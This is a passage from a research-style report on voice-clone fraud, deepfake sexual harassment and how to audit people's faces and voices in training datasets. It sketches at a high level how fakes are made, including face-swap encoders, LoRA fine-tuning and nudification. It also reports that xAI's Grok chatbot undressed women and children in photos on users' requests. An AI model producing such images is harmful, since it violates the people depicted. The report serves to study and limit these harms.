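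A voicemail greeting would also work, since it often lasts more than three seconds and anyone with the number can record it. Another common warning is that a stranger may make a silent call only to record whoever answers. Warnings about both are much easier to find than cases in which investigators traced a clone to the recording. Phone audio may also make a worse sample. Turetzky and Adi left telephone-like recordings out of their tests, so their scores don't show how well phone audio works.

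Breaches such as the one at Mercor are a proven source of recordings but not yet of clones.

The clip also limits how the clone can sound. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E copied the emotion and room echo of its sample, and Le and colleagues say that Voicebox can't take the voice from one clip and the mood from another. With either model, a clone made from Dennis's birthday speech would probably sound cheerful, which wouldn't suit a call about an emergency. This limit is already weakening, since Alania-2 accepts an instruction about speaking style along with the reference sample.

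### How much fraud is on record

Official statistics count complaints, and few of them record whether a voice was cloned. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count complaints that mentioned AI. There were about 22,000, with reported losses of about $893 million, roughly 4 percent of that year's total of nearly $21 billion. These complaints cover every use of AI, including fake investment videos and generated text, so cloned voices must account for only part of the losses.

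The Federal Trade Commission classifies fraud by the story the criminal told. For 2024, it recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors who pretended to be a relative, a company or a government office. Many of them used email or text messages, and many of the callers presumably used their own voices, so this total can't serve as an estimate of losses to voice cloning either.

Both agencies depend on what victims report. The AI figure leaves out victims who never complain or never suspect a clone, but it includes some who blame AI when the caller was a good actor, so nobody knows whether it is too high or too low overall.

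Individual cases give better evidence, though its quality varies.

In early 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Police said the fraudsters had probably downloaded existing videos of the people they imitated. This is the strongest case because both the police and the company described the method, but the fake faces may have mattered as much as the voices.

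In February 2025, callers imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked wealthy business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced and froze. A minister's voice is easy to find in speeches and interviews.

In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Florida handed over $15,000 after a call from someone who sounded like her crying daughter and claimed to have caused a car accident. The family believes the caller used AI. That is plausible, but people fell for such calls long before cloning existed, because crying and panic hide many differences between voices. Without a recording, nobody can establish whether the voice was cloned.

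### Whether people can hear a clone

In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, published listening experiments that used ElevenLabs clones of 220 people's voices. When participants heard a real clip and a clone of the same person, they judged that both clips came from one person about 80 percent of the time. When they heard single clips and judged whether each was real, they recognised the AI voices as AI only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

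Nadine Lavan and colleagues, also in 2025, played listeners 80 voices, half human and half AI-generated. Listeners took 58 percent of the clones for human, compared with 62 percent of the real voices. They were better at spotting AI voices that didn't copy a particular person, taking only 41 percent of those for human. Listeners also doubted more than a third of the real voices, so being suspicious of every voice is no solution.

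A fraudulent call could be easier or harder to recognize than the fakes in these experiments. The participants didn't know the speakers, whereas Dennis's sister has heard him talk for decades. But the participants were calm and knew that some of the voices were fake. His sister would get one call from someone who claims to need money urgently, over a phone line that removes part of the sound.

### How strong the link is

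There is good evidence that large corpora made cloning easy. According to Wang and colleagues, copying a new voice before VALL-E usually required extra training on that speaker or complicated engineering, and quality dropped sharply for unfamiliar voices. The tests above show the effect of increasing the training speech from hundreds of hours to tens of thousands. At least one freely available cloning model, F5-TTS, is known to have been trained on Emilia. Turetzky and Adi include it among their open models, and *WavTTS* reports a similarity score of 0.66 for F5-TTS's English clones, compared with 0.73 for real recordings. Anyone can run such a model at home and clone a voice from a clip of a few seconds.

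Voice cloning did not strictly require scraping. VALL-E and Voicebox learned from audiobook readings and could already clone the voices of strangers reading aloud. Volunteering to read free books is not the same as agreeing to train a cloning model, but the recordings did not come from private accounts. Scraping mainly added more speakers and more everyday speech.

There is almost no evidence that any particular victim was cloned because a corpus contained their voice. In the Hong Kong and Italian cases, the fraudsters could use public recordings as reference samples, and a model would have needed nothing else from the people they imitated. Investigators seldom name the software, so outsiders can't check which corpus it was trained on. Cloning fraud is also older than the current models. In 2019, four years before VALL-E appeared, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster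 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany. The company's insurer attributed the call to AI.

Kim and colleagues' result suggests that removing Halima's recordings from a corpus would barely change how well a model trained on it could clone her, at least if the corpus held 20 minutes of her speech. Removing the recordings of everyone in her position could have a large effect, but only if it cut the corpus to a few thousand hours. Judging by the MegaTTS 3 test, a cut from 600,000 hours to 200,000 would hardly reduce how closely cloned voices match the real ones. Copies of Emilia and YODAS are also already public, as are models trained on them.

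Removing a voice from training data may still be worth asking for on grounds of consent or law. For most people, though, it protects against fraud less than limiting who can hear their recordings, and less than having cloning services check for the speaker's agreement. A model trained on hundreds of hours of one person's speech might clone that voice more accurately than a stranger's, or from a worse clip, but nobody seems to have tested this. Testing it would require training the same model with and without that person and comparing the clones, as Kim and colleagues did for their ten readers.

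## Judge what training data adds to deepfake harassment

As with cloned voices, judging a fake image of a real person means asking how much of it comes from a training corpus and how much from the victim's own pictures. The answer depends on how the harasser makes the fake. Some harassers swap the victim's face into an existing picture or video, and others fine-tune an image generator on photos of the victim. The easiest method is to have software edit a single photo, which is how nudification turns a clothed photo into a fake nude.

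### What comes from the corpus and what comes from the victim

Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body. Early programs such as DeepFaceLab had to learn a victim's face from many pictures of it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the early models as uneven in quality and usable only by people with technical skill. Newer face swappers can work from one photo. An encoder turns the victim's face into an embedding, and a second model redraws the face in the target picture to match. Both models learned to do this from other people's faces. If the target picture is pornographic, the performer in it is a victim too, since agreeing to make pornography doesn't mean agreeing to appear in it with somebody else's face.

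Harassers who fine-tune a generator usually use a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A generator's weights sit in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves those tables alone and trains a small addition to each one:

new table = W + B × A

Suppose the original table, W, has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, multiplying them gives a table as large as W, but together they hold only 16,000 numbers. Training changes only those numbers, and the result is a small file that works with any copy of the same generator. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found many creators who said they had used as few as 20 photos of a person, and a tutorial that promised results in 15 minutes. The photos supply the victim's appearance, while the generator has already learned from its corpus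 what bodies, clothes and rooms look like.

Nudification software keeps the face, pose and background of a photo and replaces the clothes with a generated body. Whatever the photo doesn't show has to come from the training data. The best evidence is DeepNude, a 2019 app that, according to Ding and colleagues, couldn't produce images of men because it was trained only on images of women. The body in such a fake is not the victim's, but the image can still seriously harm her.

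| Method | From the training corpus | From the victim | What the harasser ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swapping | How faces vary with angle and light | One photo, or many with older programs | An altered picture or video |
| Fine-tuning | How bodies, clothes and scenes look | About 20 photos or more | A file that can produce any number of new pictures |
| Nudification | How an unclothed body looks | One photo | An altered picture |

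None of these methods requires the victim to be in a training set. Ruth, the wedding guest, is in one, but someone who wanted to harass her would take the picture directly from the photographer's website.

### From a scraped face set to a tool for making fakes

Face data in a training set can contribute to fakes of people who aren't in it. One well-documented chain leads from MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset that Microsoft withdrew in 2019, to InstantID, an add-on that lets an image generator put a given person in new pictures.

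1. **Dataset.** *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021) describes a dataset called Glint360K, with 17 million images of 360,000 people. Its makers built it by cleaning and combining MS-Celeb-1M and another collection, Celeb-500k.
2. **Encoder.** InsightFace, an open-source project for face analysis, lists Glint360K as the training data for the face encoder in its antelopev2 package.
3. **Add-on.** Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *InstantID*, used antelopev2 to compute the embedding of the person to be imitated. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) confirms that the official InstantID software uses the same package.

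InstantID needs one photo. It converts the photo's face embedding into a form the generator can use alongside a text description. A separate network guides the picture using the embedding and the positions of the eyes, the nose and two points at the mouth. Wang, Bai and colleagues left the generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, unchanged and trained only the added parts, on 50 million captioned images from the LAION-Face collection and another 10 million pictures of people gathered from the internet. They report that the result can match or beat LoRA files made from several photos.

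So at least two scraped collections went into InstantID, one to train the encoder and one to train the add-on, besides the generator's own training data. A journalist's photos in MS-Celeb-1M may have contributed very slightly to a tool that can imitate Ruth.

The evidence connecting training data to a face-swap tool is weaker. InsightFace also makes a face swapper called InSwapper-128, and its own example runs the swapper with a package called buffalo_l. The encoder in that package was trained on a dataset named WebFace600K. The name suggests that this is part of WebFace260M, but the table of models doesn't confirm it. *WebFace260M* (2021) combined a million names from MS-Celeb-1M's list with three million from the film database IMDb, then collected pictures of these people through search engines such as Google. InsightFace doesn't appear to have published which faces the swapper itself was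 trained on.

InsightFace also helped organise the 2019 competition that gave entrants faces from MS-Celeb-1M, according to *Microsoft Celeb*.

Licences have done little to limit this chain. InsightFace's page on PyPI, a site that distributes Python programs, restricts the models to non-commercial research, but the software can download them without checking who the user is. InsightFace says that it reviews every application for a face-swapping licence and refuses harmful uses, but this can only stop people who apply.

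Anyone measuring how closely an InstantID picture resembles a person should avoid InsightFace's encoders. *Picture the Epsilon* explains that a test using them would partly reuse the embedding that shaped the picture, so the paper also reports results from FaceNet, an encoder from a different family.

### Whether being in the training set makes a person easier to identify

If being in a training set makes a person easier to imitate, the encoder is a likely source of the effect. Nobody seems to have tested how inclusion affects fakes, but *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) tested its effect on face recognition.

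The test used ArcFace, an open-source system, trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 5,179,510 images of 93,431 people. ArcFace then searched for people among more than a million images of others. Its top result was the right person 79.71 percent of the time for people in the training set and 75.73 percent of the time for people outside it.

A gap of four percentage points is modest, but it would matter to someone who runs many searches. In 10,000 searches, the system would correctly identify about 400 more people if everyone being searched for had been in its training set.

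The experiment compared two different groups of people, so inclusion may not explain the whole gap. People in MS-Celeb-1M are mostly public figures, and their test photos may have been clearer or more alike. A stricter test would train the system twice, with and without the same people, as Kim and colleagues did for voices. People in the set also averaged about 55 training images each, so the result is weak evidence about someone like Ruth, who may appear in a corpus once.

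For harassment, an encoder's accuracy on people outside its training data matters more than how much lower it is than for people in the data. An encoder that can pick one of these outsiders from a million images three times in four must represent their faces quite well, so a tool built on it can imitate people it never learned from.

### Whose bodies are in the training sets

Sexual images in a training set greatly affect what a model can produce, whereas one person's face makes little difference to the set. Some of those images show people who never agreed to their publication. Ding and colleagues cite audits that found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or known child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, LAION-400M and ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photos.

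Those datasets contained sexual images because their makers were collecting pictures of everything, whereas the makers of early face-swap models chose such images deliberately. Ding and colleagues report that these face-swap developers combined public face datasets with selected sexual images, mostly of women. Ding and colleagues also describe the non-consensual use of nude images in deepfake research, so the problem isn't limited to anonymous forums.

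A professional performer's contract to make a film does not necessarily cover training a model. Performers are also direct targets. Hawkins and colleagues found that 14 of the 100 most downloaded models of real people on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, depicted adult performers. Some creators also fine-tune models on sexual images, and one told users that this made the model's output more explicit.

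Nobody can say what share of the sexual images in a corpus came from people who objected, because the datasets don't record consent. Linking a particular nudification app to a particular corpus is also hard. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) states that such tools typically build on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a newer family of generators that anyone can download. That is plausible, but the institute didn't run any of the tools, and Ding and colleagues note that the apps don't reveal which model they use. A victim who wants to sue over the training data would first have to identify the model in court.

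Filtering the training data is only a partial remedy. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce illegal images after their developers had filtered it. People can also fine-tune a downloadable model on the material its developer left out.

### How much harassment there is

Researchers have counted websites, visits, models, requests and victims. Only the last of these directly measures harm, and it is the hardest to count.

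#### Nudification websites

For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) went through 20 nudification websites step by step in July 2024. They thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to such a service, so they uploaded no photos, and their results describe what the sites advertised.

- Nineteen sites specialised in undressing women.
- Eighteen offered automatic undressing, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene.
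- Ten told users somewhere that they needed the person's consent, but only seven did so outside their terms of service.
- Seven required the person in the photo to be an adult, and all seven mentioned this only in their terms.

The sites also recruit others to sell for them. Five of the 20 let their highest-paying customers connect their own software to the service. An article on USENIX's website about the same research reports commissions of up to 50 percent for people who bring in new customers.

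In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites that make sexual images from photos of real people, for as little as $1 a picture. The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that the sites had a combined total of about 40.1 million unique visitors a month. The number of people is probably lower, because someone who visits three sites is counted three times. Many visitors may also never make an image. In 2023, the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month, but it looked at only 34 sites, so the two totals can't be used to measure how much demand grew.

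The figures for phone apps are even harder to interpret. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 102 listings in Google's and Apple's app stores for apps that could remove clothes from photos of women. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times. Some may be ordinary photo editors that allow this use, so most of the downloads could be unrelated to nudification.

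#### Models of named people

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 publicly downloadable models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". People downloaded these models almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80 percent were LoRA files. The researchers also hand-labelled a sample of roughly 2,080 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96 percent of them depicted women.

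The tag is misleading, as is the name of MS-Celeb-1M. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers. Production was also concentrated, with 2,804 users uploading all of the models and one of them uploading 975.

The researchers generated no images, so they don't know how people used the models. About 14.5 percent of the models had the tag "sexy", but creators had a reason to hide sexual purposes because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. The count also leaves out models that people share privately, and one model can produce any number of images. The count is reliable for public models but a poor guide to the number of images.

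#### Grok

The largest documented episode of deepfake harassment needed no special model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photos. They typically asked in replies to pictures the women had posted themselves, and Grok posted the results in the same thread. Some of the images showed children. Ding and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Grok was producing more than 6,700 images an hour.

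X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, but journalists found that others could still reach it through Grok's website and app. Further restrictions followed on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for requests to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted in roughly the two weeks before 11 January. There were still about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

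These are requests, not images, and a keyword search also picks up some harmless posts and misses requests in unusual wording. The fall after January is consistent with the restrictions working, but public attention faded at the same time, and some people may have moved to other tools. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found links to general-purpose tools such as Grok and Meta AI, as well as to dedicated sites, in nudification threads on the forum 4chan.

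#### Victims

Surveys ask about different things, so their results vary widely. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15 percent of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A single well-known case could lead every student in a school of 1,000 to say yes, so this figure doesn't measure how many students are victims. The same paper cites a British figure that 13 percent of teenagers had "experienced" such an image, which may include those who only saw one.

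A Spanish survey comes closer to counting victims. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports that one in five young people in the survey said someone had targeted them this way when they were minors. That is surprisingly high next to the British figure, and the wording of the question may explain part of the difference. But people can't report fakes they don't know about, which would make the figure too low.

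Counts of known cases are minimums. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report of about 600 affected students at nearly 90 schools around the world. If the surveys are even roughly right, those students are a tiny fraction of the total. Ding and colleagues also cite research that found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let students keep their photos out of the yearbook. This protects them from someone who needs a picture to edit, but only if that person can't find another photo of them.

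### What the law targets

Lawmakers have mostly targeted the people who make or share fake sexual images and the platforms that carry them. More recent laws also cover the tools.

| Law | Whom it targets | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025 | People who publish the images, and platforms | Bans publication without consent, whether the image is real or fake, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image |
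| Arkansas, 2025 | Developers and providers of image generators | Lets the attorney general sue if a tool without reasonable safeguards produced a deepfake |
| Minnesota, passed in May 2026 | Owners of websites, apps and other services | Bans them from letting users nudify images |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People who make or request the images | Makes this a crime when the adult shown hasn't consented, since 6 February 2026 |
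| UK Crime and Policing Act, approved on 29 April 2026 | Suppliers of nudification tools, and platforms | Makes it a crime to supply the tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing reported images |

The Take It Down Act's duty on platforms took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. At the state level, Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found only five that explicitly mention technology companies. One, in Texas, does so partly to exempt developers of publicly available AI software. The count does not include the Minnesota law, which came later.

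In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content, and the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated media. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and share fake sexual images of someone without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. During 2026, EU lawmakers also moved to ban nudification systems under the AI Act, so the final wording and start date of that ban are worth checking.

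None of these laws regulates what goes into a training corpus. A developer could comply with Arkansas's law by blocking certain requests without changing the corpus. People whose intimate images are in a dataset have to rely on the privacy and biometric laws described earlier, or on copyright if they took the pictures themselves. Child sexual abuse material is the exception, because possessing it is already a crime.

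### Whether any of this has worked

It is too early to judge the newest laws, because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue gathered its traffic figures before the UK approved its ban on nudification tools and before US platforms had to meet the 48-hour deadline. Older rules had little visible effect on nudification sites. The UK has required age checks on pornographic websites and apps since July 2025, yet only two of the 163 nudification sites that the institute could reach from the UK in April 2026 had them.

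The evidence is better about companies that withdrew a service. Mr.DeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a provider it depended on cut it off. The institute found numerous nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026 but none when it searched for the same terms in June. General editing apps that allow the same misuse are harder to find by name and may still be there.

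When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to a 404 Media report that Ding and colleagues cite. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban made many models harder to find, though private copies presumably survive.

Money also seems to matter. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked promotion of nudification apps on Reddit. Mentions of the most promoted app dropped sharply after October 2025, when its owner changed the terms so it could end rewards and remove users' credits. The owner probably wasn't trying to reduce abuse, but the drop suggests that many people who spread these links do it for the rewards.

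Most of the websites also depend on a few large companies. An audit of 85 nudification sites, which Ding and colleagues cite, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Those companies could make the sites slower, less convenient or unreachable without knowing what data the models were trained on.

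## Count the faces and voices in a corpus

Anyone deciding whether to use, clean or withdraw a corpus needs to know roughly how many people are in it. A large corpus has too many files to check one by one. CommonPool, the web-scraped image dataset described earlier, has 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, and a person checking one every second without a break would need about 400 years. Auditors instead check a random sample and estimate the total from it.

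Hong and colleagues did this for CommonPool in four steps:

1. **Sample.** In April 2025 they downloaded the smallest version of the dataset, which holds 12.8 million randomly chosen pairs, or 0.1 percent of the whole.
2. **Flag.** Software read any text inside the images, then searched that text and the captions for keywords and for patterns such as names and card numbers.
3. **Check.** The researchers looked at the flagged images themselves and threw out the mistakes. There were many, because the software took random strings of digits for account numbers.
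4. **Scale up.** They multiplied what was left by 1,000 and calculated a range to allow for the luck of the draw.

The sample contained passports, driving licences, credit cards and children's birth certificates. The auditors estimated the total number of résumés, many of which show a person's face next to their name, phone number and address.

### From 168 résumés to an estimate

The keyword search flagged 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters, and 3,634 of those images could still be downloaded. After the researchers removed illegible and obviously fake documents, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. That left 168, which scales to 168,000 in the full dataset.

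The count of a rare item typically varies from one random sample to another by about its own square root, which here is 13. The usual 95 percent range extends 1.96 times that, or about 25 résumés, in each direction, which gives 143,000 to 193,000 for the whole corpus.

The published range is wider, from 136,000 to 200,000, because the researchers made several estimates. The more ranges an auditor calculates, the more likely at least one is to miss the true value. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the 5 percent risk of error among the estimates. Three estimates get 1.67 percent each, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39. The range then extends 31 résumés each way, from 137,000 to 199,000, which matches the published figures apart from rounding.

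The relative margin of error depends mostly on how many items the auditor finds, and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. Before any correction, finding 168 items gives a margin of about 15 percent, while 17 would give about 48 percent and 1,680 about 5 percent.

This range accounts only for sampling error. The audit also missed résumés in other languages, people with no public profile, and text that the software misread. In a test on 100 images, the software recovered 68 percent of the words. The true number of résumé images is therefore probably well above 168,000. That number can't be treated as a count of people, since 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

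### What the face blurring missed

To protect the people in the pictures, CommonPool's makers ran a face detector called SCRFD on every image and stored a box around each face it found. The download script blurs the boxed areas unless the user turns blurring off.

In its makers' own test, SCRFD found 90.53 percent of the real faces (its recall), and 75.87 percent of its detections were real faces (its precision). On that evidence, blurring that relies on SCRFD should miss nearly one face in ten.

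Hong and colleagues compared this with a set of 142 images whose text linked a full name to that person's religion, race or sexual orientation. Faces appeared in 139 of them, and the detector had boxed faces in 119 of those. The other 20, or about 14 percent, would have been left unblurred. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent range runs from roughly 9 to 20 percent, so the detector may have done no worse here than in the makers' test. But a missed face matters most when the text names the person, as it did in these images.

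For the dataset as a whole, the auditors needed a larger sample and a second detector:

1. They took 100,000 random images and ran Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face detector, on them.
2. Rekognition found a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none.
3. The researchers looked at all 1,445. They saw human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in 234.
4. Dividing 854 by 100,000 gives 0.854 percent, and 0.854 percent of 12.8 billion is about 109 million.

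The corrected range is 100 to 119 million, which is why the paper reports "at least 100 million". Even the middle figure, 109 million, is probably too low. It leaves out about 1,500 sampled images in which SCRFD found some faces but Rekognition found more, as well as faces that both detectors missed. In the makers' test, Rekognition missed 6.25 percent of faces. If its misses were independent of SCRFD's, the total would rise to 109 ÷ 0.9375, or about 116 million. Small, dark faces are probably hard for both detectors, so the number they both missed may be larger.

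Most of the missed faces cover less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name. Each image in this sample represents 128,000 in the dataset, so about 6.7 million images may combine an unblurred face with a name (the simple 95 percent range is roughly 5 to 8.5 million). Another 48 images clearly showed a child under 13, which scales to about 6 million.

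The boxes also help people who want to collect faces. CommonPool contains links to pictures, not the pictures, so its makers could only publish instructions for blurring, which list the position of every detected face next to the image's address. Anyone can use those positions to cut out the faces instead.

An auditor should also look at the data attached to each picture. About 102,000 images in the sample of 12.8 million had location tags. The researchers re-read the data for 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6 percent, and about 6 percent of those also gave a full name. That suggests the full dataset has some 29 million images with a precise location, of which about 1.7 million also give a name, though the name may be the photographer's.

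### Correct a count for the detector's mistakes

An auditor may also want to know how many images show a face at all. A raw count from a detector includes false alarms and leaves out misses, and there is a simple correction for both:

true number ≈ number flagged × precision ÷ recall

Applied to the 100,000 sampled images, with the error rates from the makers' test, it gives:

| Detector | Images flagged | After correction | Scaled to 12.8 billion |
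|---|---|---|---|
| SCRFD | About 25,000 | About 21,000 | 2.7 billion |
| Rekognition | About 19,000 | About 17,400 | 2.2 billion |

The two totals differ by half a billion, even though both detectors ran on the same images, because error rates measured on one set of pictures rarely hold exactly on another.

An auditor can check a sample of the corpus by hand instead of relying on error rates measured on other data. Suppose the detector flags 25 percent of images. The auditor checks 500 flagged images and 500 unflagged ones, and finds real faces in 380 of the flagged images (76 percent) and 10 of the unflagged ones (2 percent). The estimated share of images with a face is then 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 20.5 percent. Checking 1,000 images takes an afternoon and also shows which kinds of face the detector misses.

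A random sample is nearly useless for finding one particular person. If Ruth's wedding photo appears once in CommonPool, a 0.1 percent sample has a one in a thousand chance of including it. Finding her means searching the whole corpus, and a text search for her name would miss a photo captioned "guests at a June wedding." Famous people are much easier to find. Hong and colleagues searched for about 48,000 well-known names and found 45,829 of them in the captions or image text of the small sample, though a name in a caption doesn't prove that the person is in the picture.

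### Count the voices

Voices are harder to count, because a recording can contain several people and a scraped corpus seldom has reliable speaker labels. *Speaker clustering* means working out how many people speak in a set of recordings and who speaks in each clip. *Speaker Recognition in the Wild* (2022) describes the usual steps. Software cuts each recording at the silences, so each piece should contain only one speaker. An encoder computes an embedding for each piece, and a clustering program groups pieces with similar embeddings. The number of groups is the first estimate of the number of speakers.

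The program may split Halima into two speakers if she records some episodes in a studio and others on her phone, which makes the total too high. It may also merge two guests who sound alike, which makes the total too low.

*WenetSpeech4TTS* (2024), which describes a 12,800-hour Mandarin corpus, deals with splitting by merging any two groups whose centres have a cosine similarity above 0.75. *Indic DiarBench* (2026), which describes a set of test recordings in Indian languages, avoids much of the problem by taking web audio from only one video per channel, using clustering to look for people who appear in more than one video, and then checking by hand.

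Few makers report how often their grouping is right. *Towards Human-like Multimodal Conversational Agent by Generating Engaging Speech* (2025) is an exception. It reports that the software correctly assigned 95.49 percent of 602 hand-labelled clips, making about 27 mistakes. But the clips came from only 20 dialogues, and sorting a few voices within one conversation is much easier than recognising the same person across thousands of recordings.

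An auditor can correct the total by listening to a sample of the groups. Suppose the software reports 12,000 speakers:

- The auditor plays 200 random groups, each next to the group most similar to it, and hears the same person in 30 of the pairs. That is 15 percent, or 1,800 groups with a double. If they form pairs, the software has counted 900 people twice, and the total falls to 11,100.
- The auditor then listens for a second voice inside 200 groups and finds one in 10 of them. That is 5 percent, or about 600 hidden people, and the total rises to 11,700.

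This won't catch a person who appears in two groups that sound nothing alike. Kato cites a test on ten voice actors in which a speaker encoder had an equal error rate of 2.6 percent when the actors kept to one style and 25.1 percent when they changed between character voices. A corpus with a lot of drama or animation may therefore contain fewer people than the software reports.

Clustering also requires computing an embedding for everyone in the sample, which Illinois law may treat as collecting voiceprints. Auditors can reduce that risk by using the smallest useful sample and deleting the embeddings afterwards.

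### Find named voices and record their consent

The easiest way to find a named person is to search the titles, channel names and transcripts that come with the audio. In *Sound Check* (2025), Agnew, Barnett and colleagues examined nine widely used or very large audio datasets and built a public website where people can search them for their own work. The datasets contain the voiceprints of tens of thousands of people, and several include enough information to work out the speakers' names. When the researchers listened to samples from AudioSet, a collection of links to YouTube clips, they found many videos that were over ten years old and had fewer than 1,000 views, some showing children talking to the camera.

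For voices without labels, the auditor can compare each speaker group with a verified clip of the person. A match is only a reason to listen more closely, because the software can name the wrong person. Kato tested how often this happens when software has to pick the speaker from 1,168 Japanese voice actors. The best combination of encoders was wrong about 2.6 percent of the time. When the known and unknown recordings came from different sessions, as they would in most audits, the error rate was still 13 percent after further corrections.

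Once the auditor has a list of speakers, each one needs a consent entry. A small invented corpus shows what the record could look like:

| Speaker | Source | Hours | Who gave permission | Cloning allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | Studio session | 10 | The speaker, on a signed form | No |
| 0002 | Halima's podcast | 40 | Halima, through a Creative Commons label | Never asked |
| 0003 | A guest on the podcast | 1 | Nobody | Never asked |
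| 0004 | Volunteer audiobook | 6 | The speaker, by releasing the recording | Never asked |

The maker of this corpus could truthfully claim permission for 56 of its 57 hours, even though only one speaker in four signed a form, the signed forms cover 18 percent of the hours, and nobody agreed to cloning. An auditor should therefore report speakers and hours separately.

### Find the real voice behind synthetic speech

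A corpus can imitate a real person without containing any recordings of that person. *Building and Evaluating a Synthetic Bengali Speech Resource for Telecom Customer Care* (2026) describes a dataset of customer-service speech in which every clip is synthetic. The makers cloned the voice from a recording of one woman, with her permission. An auditor who searched for genuine customer calls would find none and could easily overlook her. Lee and colleagues did not ask permission from the many speakers their dataset imitates.

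Identifying whom a clip imitates from the sound alone is hard. Using a general English encoder, Kato found that about half the clones of people who weren't on a list of actors were wrongly matched to an actor who was. At the same matching threshold, the encoder missed 32 percent of one system's clones of actors on the list. An encoder trained on Japanese voice actors reduced the false matches to between 1.5 and 10 percent, which is still too many for an automatic decision.

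A record made when the clip was generated is much better evidence, but it may not exist. In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, Chang and Zhu (2026) audited a private collection of synthetic Japanese speech about handing over patients between carers. They had access to the internal records of 113 clips, totaling about an hour and a half. Every clip had its audio, transcript and checklist of facts, but the records didn't include which speech generator had made it, and the labels used for other models can refer to different versions over time. Chang and Zhu conclude that exact tracing isn't yet possible.

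They were studying how the clips came about, but their argument also applies to whose voices the clips resemble. If two different processes can produce the same stored file, no later analysis of that file can show which one did. A clip in an invented voice that happens to sound like Dennis can be indistinguishable from a clip cloned from his birthday speech. To tell them apart, the maker has to record each clip's generator and version, the reference sample or preset voice, and the consent of the person in the sample.

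### Compare outside audits with what makers disclose

Outsiders could audit CommonPool because anyone can download it, but commercial speech collections are rarely open. Agnew and colleagues counted 77 proprietary datasets in audio AI papers from May 2023 to May 2024, of which 61 had never been released. Even open datasets can become hard to check. When they tried to download AudioSet in 2024, they found that YouTube's limits on automated access, which also slow down scrapers, would make the job take several months.

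Surveys of many datasets can also mislead readers who don't check what the surveys count. Agnew and colleagues found that only 24 percent of 80 speech datasets came from scraping. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* that 69 percent of speech data came from YouTube. The two studies looked at different collections, but their results probably differ mainly because the first counted datasets and the second measured the amount of data. A few huge scraped sets, such as YODAS, contain more speech than dozens of small studio ones.

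Longpre and colleagues also traced datasets back to their original sources. Only 26 percent of the speech hours were in datasets with a non-commercial licence, but 78 percent had a non-commercial restriction somewhere in their sources. The study covers licences and terms of use, so it can't show how many speakers gave any consent.

Dataset makers know things that outsiders can't find out, but they tend to disclose them in general terms. CommonPool's datasheet warned that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". The warning was correct, but it took an audit to quantify the sensitive data. Agnew and colleagues have adapted the datasheet format for audio, adding questions about consent, copyright and who is represented.

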